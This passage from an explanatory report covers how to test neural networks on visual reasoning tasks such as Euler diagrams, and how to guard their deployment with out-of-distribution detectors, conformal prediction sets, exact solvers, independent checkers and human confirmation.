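- If they contain the same problems, and thick lines turn 60 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, the interval is 2.3 to 5.7 points.

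Some failures appear only when several features change together. In I-RAVEN-X, o3-mini's score fell by 11.2 points with irrelevant attributes and by 5.4 with uncertain values. If these losses added up, o3-mini would have scored 64.4% with both, but it scored 17.0%. Five features with two settings each have 32 combinations, so researchers can test them all. With more features, they can cover every pair and sample the rest.

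### Confirm that the answer is unchanged

Programs that generate puzzles make mistakes. Mondorf and colleagues checked all their puzzles by hand and found that 6.2% had an inconsistent rule or examples that left the rule ambiguous. They corrected these before testing any models. That fault rate is almost three times the 2.2% error rate that remained after Euler Net's retraining, so leaving the faults in could easily hide real differences between good networks.

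For Euler diagrams, a program can recompute the relation from the final coordinates and line widths, and discard drawings in which a thick line fills the gap between two circles. People who haven't seen the answer key should then solve a sample. In a similar check, Mondorf and colleagues asked an independent annotator to name the concept behind each puzzle, and the annotator chose the intended one 96.75% of the time.

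Some disagreements are about the rule itself, such as whether mirror images count as different. If a test treats them as different, the training examples or instructions need to establish this. Otherwise, researchers should report results for mirror-image pairs separately.

### Supply the correct symbols

Researchers can check whether a network misread a picture by giving its reasoning part the correct symbols, such as "blue inside green". If accuracy recovers, the network had misread the picture. If accuracy stays low, the rule is a problem, though the network may have misread the picture as well. The test should also include familiar problems, to show how well the reasoning part handles symbols in general.

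Many networks don't have a separate part that accepts symbols, so researchers usually train a classifier on a network's internal features instead. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain the information, but the network may not use it.

Li and colleagues used a more direct method on models that process images and text. They made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as the number of objects, then replaced the model's internal features for one image with those for the other at a chosen layer. If the answer changed, the later layers were using that information. Simple recognition depended mainly on the first third of the layers, while counting and reading text also involved the middle third.

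### Hide part of the problem

An answers-only control shows whether a network can succeed without seeing the question. Researchers should report its score for each type of problem, because the overall score can hide a type that is easier to solve from the answers alone. On PGM puzzles with a single rule, the answers-only network of Barrett and colleagues scored 23.6% overall, but 30.1% on OR puzzles and 15.7% on progressions.

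The grape task needs a control that hides the first picture, since the second is enough to find the answer. The original monkey experiment, as Dong and colleagues describe it, had a better safeguard. It used four jars in two pairs, with one grape in each pair. If the first jar was empty, its partner certainly held a grape, while each of the other two had a 50% chance of holding one. A monkey that only avoided the empty jar would choose the partner a third of the time. Euler Net's version has only two jars, so avoiding the empty one always leads to the grape.

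Li and colleagues test multimodal models with black images as a control, and questions that a model answers correctly this way don't count towards its vision score. A model that gets 40% of the questions right with black images therefore can't score above 60% for vision, even if it interprets every image correctly. Comparisons between models should include the black-image score for this reason.

### Repeat the training and report the worst case

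If one run in five fails, as happened with the networks that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on squiggles, a study with five runs has a 33% chance of missing the problem, and a study with ten runs has an 11% chance. It takes 14 runs to bring the chance below 5%.

Researchers should publish the result of every run on every style, with confidence intervals, and highlight the lowest. The lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck, especially in small tests. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points with 28 problems, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. Retesting the worst style on new problems shows how much of its low score was due to chance.

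### Keep one generator untouched

If researchers use the changed pictures to choose between networks, those pictures become validation data. Puebla and Bowers avoided this in their main tests by using none of the 13 new styles for training or choosing settings. In Euler Net's retraining loop, however, the program that generated the test problems also generated the training data.

Published tests have a similar problem. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so Mondorf and colleagues could not rule out that recent models had trained on its puzzles. Their generator can keep making new puzzles, but it builds them all from a fixed set of layouts, actions and ways of selecting objects. A model that trained on enough of these puzzles might learn patterns specific to that generator. A second generator, written by other people and used only once, at the end, would help detect this.

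### Test people on the same items

Testing people on the changed diagrams can show whether the changes are fair. If people also lose 20 points when the lines get thicker, the diagrams have probably become harder to read, and we can learn little about a network's particular weaknesses from a similar loss.

A comparison of people and models should give both the same items in the same form. In the study by Beger and colleagues, people always saw pictures. The model o3 did slightly better than people with text and far worse with pictures, so the result depends on the format. The researchers also collected people's rules only for puzzles those people had solved, so the rules behind their mistakes are unknown.

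Results from people can also help to interpret a network's failures. Ando and Mineshima tested two language models, and both did worst with line diagrams. They report that in earlier experiments, people reasoned roughly as well with line diagrams as with Euler diagrams, so line diagrams are not inherently hard to reason with. However, the models received a version made of typed characters.

Barrett and colleagues decided against a human baseline for PGM because their networks had far more practice than people get. Too much practice makes IQ tests less informative even for people. A human trial could still show which changes people find natural. Barrett and colleagues expect that someone who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could also apply it to the colour of shapes, but might not know what XOR means for sizes.

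Networks and people finding the same tasks harder is only weak evidence that they reason alike. Puebla and Bowers report that relational match-to-sample is harder than same-different for animals and children, and GAMR's accuracy on new styles is also lower on relational match-to-sample (69.2%) than on same-different (79.8%). But relational match-to-sample has six shapes per picture instead of two, which could make it harder for almost any system.

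### Choosing the changes to test

This protocol can never be complete, because a network that handles 13 new styles may fail on the 14th. Barrett and colleagues accept that their own regimes are "in no way exhaustive" and argue that there is no single correct way for a network to generalise. Testers therefore have to choose which changes to include based on the network's intended use.

For a program that reads scanned textbook diagrams, the relevant changes include line width, print quality, tilt and conversion to greyscale. Developers could collect real scans, measure how much each feature varies, and use those ranges in the test. They should include rare combinations as well as typical ones, because an average score over typical scans could hide a style on which the program always fails.

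Researchers need a harsher test to claim that a network has learned the general rule. Puebla and Bowers call for severe testing, which means looking for changes likely to make a network fail, before crediting it with humanlike abilities.

Tartaglini and colleagues found a possible way to predict which styles a model will fail on. For each style, they measured how similar their CLIP transformer's internal features were for different objects. The model did badly on the five styles with the highest similarity and was almost perfect on all the others except arrows. They chose the dividing line between high and low similarity after seeing the results, so it needs to be confirmed on new styles. But the measure uses only pictures of single objects and requires no further training, so researchers could use it to find risky styles before running the full test.

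## What a good test score justifies when such a system is used

Suppose a network answers 8,000 independent test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^8000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.037%, and smaller when p is higher. This gives the earlier limit of about 0.04% at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

Euler Net scored 100% on the grape task. When Dong and colleagues changed the colours of the circles, it got 25% of the answers wrong, which is more than 600 times this limit.

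### Which assumption failed

The calculation assumes that later questions come from the same process as the test questions. The colour change broke this assumption because every test picture had the training colours.

The test may also have been less independent than the calculation requires, because Dong and colleagues used the same 8,000 records for validation and testing. If only half were kept for the final test, the limit would double to 0.075%. That increase is far too small to explain an error rate of 25%.

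Even a small share of unfamiliar pictures can push the error rate well above the limit for familiar ones. If one picture in 667 has new colours and Euler Net gets 25% of these wrong, they add 0.0375 percentage points to the error rate, which equals the limit for familiar pictures. If one in 20 has new colours, they add 1.25 points.

Many users need to know a network's error rate on the inputs they will actually have, and a test that samples those inputs can estimate it. Dong and colleagues are right that even a perfect test score doesn't prove symbolic-level reasoning, but these users don't need a network that is right on every possible input.

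### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One safeguard is a detector that scores how unusual each picture looks and passes the most unusual ones to a person. Many detectors rely on the trained network itself. Some use its confidence, such as the highest probability it gives to any answer, and others measure how far its internal features for the picture are from those for the training pictures.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on photographs of skin lesions. They trained networks on photographs without ink marks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, then tested them on photographs with marks. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, so a useful detector should flag both. But most detectors were worse at flagging green, purple and black ink than red ink, which resembles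 the lesions.

None of the 40 detectors had an AUC above 0.75 for the green, purple and black marks, even with the best settings for each. AUC measures how well a detector's scores rank marked photographs above unmarked ones. If the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.75 that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked photographs catches about a quarter of the marked ones.

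Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why detectors of unfamiliar inputs fail in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network learns only the features that help it choose between its training answers, and these may not distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had not learned to tell dogs from cats.

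The same can happen with circles. In the earlier line-width example, circles drawn in thick lines with radii of 10 and 20 pixels have the same ink counts as circles drawn in normal lines with radii of 20 and 40 pixels. A detector that uses only these counts finds nothing unusual, although the ink-counting network has misread both radii.

Small changes are especially hard to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.59 for most detectors on photographs that differ slightly from the training set, and better results for larger changes. Small changes can still harm performance, as when ResNet-50 got worse at the same-different task after lines were made one pixel wider.

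The changes that some detectors miss are mostly the less harmful ones. In *VLA-Scope* (2026), a study of robots, a detector flagged every camera change but only 61% of layout changes. It missed 216 of 1,400 altered runs. The robot failed in 45 of those missed runs (21%), compared with 51% of the runs that the detector flagged.

For computer-made diagrams, a simpler check may work better. A short program can compare the colours, line widths and number of circles with a list of permitted values. It would have caught the random colours in the grape test, but it can't catch a change in a feature that isn't on the list.

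### Giving a set of answers

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low. However, Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that this misses confident errors, because a picture can change a network's internal features without changing its confidence.

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any trained network:

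1. Researchers set aside some labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on, called the calibration set. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each example, they calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct answer.
3. They sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new picture, they calculate the score of every possible answer and keep those at or below the cutoff.

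Suppose the cutoff is 0.8, and the network gives "inside" a probability of 70%, "overlaps" 25% and "apart" 5%. The scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, so the set contains "inside" and "overlaps". The system could then ask a person to decide.

If the new picture comes from the same process as the calibration examples, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, although its sets of answers will be larger.

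The guarantee holds on average over all pictures, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it need not hold for every subgroup. It also doesn't apply separately to the pictures that get a single answer. If 60% of pictures get a single answer, and the system makes the permitted errors on 10% of all pictures, all within that group, one in six of the single answers is wrong.

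A change in appearance undermines the counting argument because, with new colours, the correct answer may get a much lower probability than it did in calibration. Its score is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held for familiar medical images but failed for images from a different source. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new source restored the guarantee, but this requires someone to notice the change and label those images.

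The loss of coverage is limited if few pictures are unfamiliar. *C-GRPO* (2026) bounds this loss using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If one picture in 20 comes from a new source, this distance is at most 0.05, and coverage falls from 90% to 85% at worst. If every picture has a new colour, the distance is 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

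### Sets of sums and sets of digits

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to systems such as DeepProbLog. Its method, COCOCO, makes one set of possible sums and another of possible digit pairs. It then removes every pair whose sum is not in the first set, and every sum that no pair in the second set adds up to. If each original set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, each revised set is guaranteed to contain it at least 80% of the time.

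COCOCO was tested on MNIST-EvenOdd, where systems tend to learn reasoning shortcuts. Revision reduced the set of digit pairs from all 100 possible pairs to 12.13 on average, and the revised set included the correct pair 90% of the time.

Most of this reduction seems to come from arithmetic. Each sum in this task can come from eight pairs on average, and the set of sums had 1.55 members on average, which gives 8 × 1.55 = 12.4 pairs. The network's reading of the digits apparently contributed almost nothing. The large set at least shows this uncertainty, whereas DeepProbLog's single best reading was correct only 13% of the time.

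On chest X-rays, the revision reduced the average number of possible symptom combinations from 5.30 to 2.90, but coverage fell from 91% to 83%. The researchers took the calibration and evaluation examples from the same test set, so their results don't show what happens when the images look different. Calibrating the digit sets requires labelled digits, which these systems often train without.

### Handing the deduction to an exact solver

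An exact solver applies known rules without error, so any mistake must come from its input or from how someone wrote the rules. In *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving*, Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020) tested such a solver on 3,000 sudokus with handwritten digits. A network read the digits, and the solver filled in the rest.

The network read 94.75% of the digits correctly, but the solver correctly solved only 14.67% of the puzzles. A puzzle had 36.2 given digits on average, and the chance of reading all of them correctly is about 0.9475^36.2, or 14%.

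Most of the failures were easy to notice, because a misread digit usually made the puzzle impossible. Mulamba and colleagues then gave the solver the network's probabilities for every digit and had it find the most likely reading that gave a valid, unique solution. The last column below is 100% minus the other two results.

| Digits read correctly | What the solver received | Right solution | No solution | Wrong solution |
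|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.75% | Most likely digits | 14.67% | 84.43% | 0.90% |
| 94.75% | All probabilities | 92.93% | 0% | 7.07% |
| 99.38% | Most likely digits | 80.1% | 19.6% | 0.3% |
| 99.38% | All probabilities | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% |

Using the probabilities greatly increased the number of correct solutions. But with the weaker reader, it also raised the share of wrong solutions that looked valid, from 0.90% to 7.07%. The method that doesn't use them is better if a person can handle the failures and an unnoticed error would be serious.

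A solver is less likely to detect a misread Euler diagram than a misread sudoku, because all 16 combinations of relations in Euler Net's table are possible. If a network reads an overlap as containment, the solver receives a different but valid problem and finds no contradiction.

Guaranteeing that the output obeys the rules doesn't solve this problem. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that adjusts a network's probabilities until the most likely values satisfy every rule. The sudoku boards it produces always obey the rules, but only 66% are correct. The strongest comparable method got 25% correct.

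A solver makes it easier to adapt a system to a new appearance. *NeurASP* (2023) describes a sudoku solver whose digit reader took greyscale images. To handle a coloured variant, the reader needed three colour channels and new training, while the solver needed only the variant's extra rules. The reader reached 100% accuracy with just 70 training examples.

### Checking the answer independently

A separate program can check an answer regardless of how the system found it. In a machine-checked proof, for example, every step is written in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Users then have to trust the checker, but not the person or network that wrote the proof.

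Some answers are easy to check even without a proof. When GPT-5 draws an Euler diagram to show that three statements can all be true at once, a program can measure the circles and reject a diagram that doesn't match the statements. A diagram can't show that three statements are incompatible, so that answer would need a proof.

These checks begin after the problem has been translated into formal statements. If a network misreads an overlap as containment and writes "all blue are green", the checker will accept any valid proof from this false premise. In their rsbench paper, Bortolotti and colleagues likewise note that wrong symbols undermine formal verification of systems that depend on them.

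A second source can help check the translation. The geometry system in *From Symbolic Perception to Logical Deduction* (2026) turns a diagram into formal statements, then uses the problem's text to filter out irrelevant or misleading ones. For Euler diagrams without text, a program could redraw the circles from the coordinates the network found and compare the result with the original picture. This would show if the network had read a circle as twice its actual size. The check wouldn't work with a network that outputs only "inside" or "overlaps".

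### When the range of inputs is controlled

A good test score best justifies relying on a network when all the diagrams come from one program with fixed colours, line widths and image size. Developers can then test the network on a random sample of the diagrams users submit, and the 0.04% limit applies to later diagrams from the same source. At 1,000 diagrams a day, this means fewer than three errors a week on average. That may be acceptable for sorting practice exercises, but not for decisions where a single error could cause serious harm.

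If the program's original files store the circles' centres and radii, a network may not be necessary. A network is more useful when only screenshots or printed copies remain, though printing and scanning can add variation that the program did not produce.

The range of diagrams also has to stay controlled. A software update might change the default line width, so developers should repeat the test after each update and keep checking a random sample of answers. If the error rate rises to 1%, a sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

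Monitoring the inputs alone may not be enough. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and no input monitor gave a reliable warning. Monitoring that used the correct answers worked, but only once those answers arrived, which could take months or years in the study's mental-health setting. For Euler diagrams, a person can supply the correct answer within seconds.

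### When inputs vary freely

If users can submit any drawing, developers can't easily define the population of drawings a test should represent. A sample of last month's drawings provides little evidence about drawings that come from a new textbook or a different app next month.

Combining the four safeguards helps less than their individual catch rates suggest, because one misreading can get past all of them. A thick-line drawing, for example, may have features that look normal to the detector but lead the network to a confident wrong answer. The conformal set then contains only that answer, and the solver and the proof checker both work from the same false premise. If each safeguard caught 75% of misreadings, the share getting past all four would be 0.4% only if the safeguards failed independently.

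A network can still be useful if a person checks its reading of the diagram against the picture before relying on the answer. For an Euler diagram, the system could display "blue is inside green" next to the picture and wait for the user to confirm it before the solver draws a conclusion.
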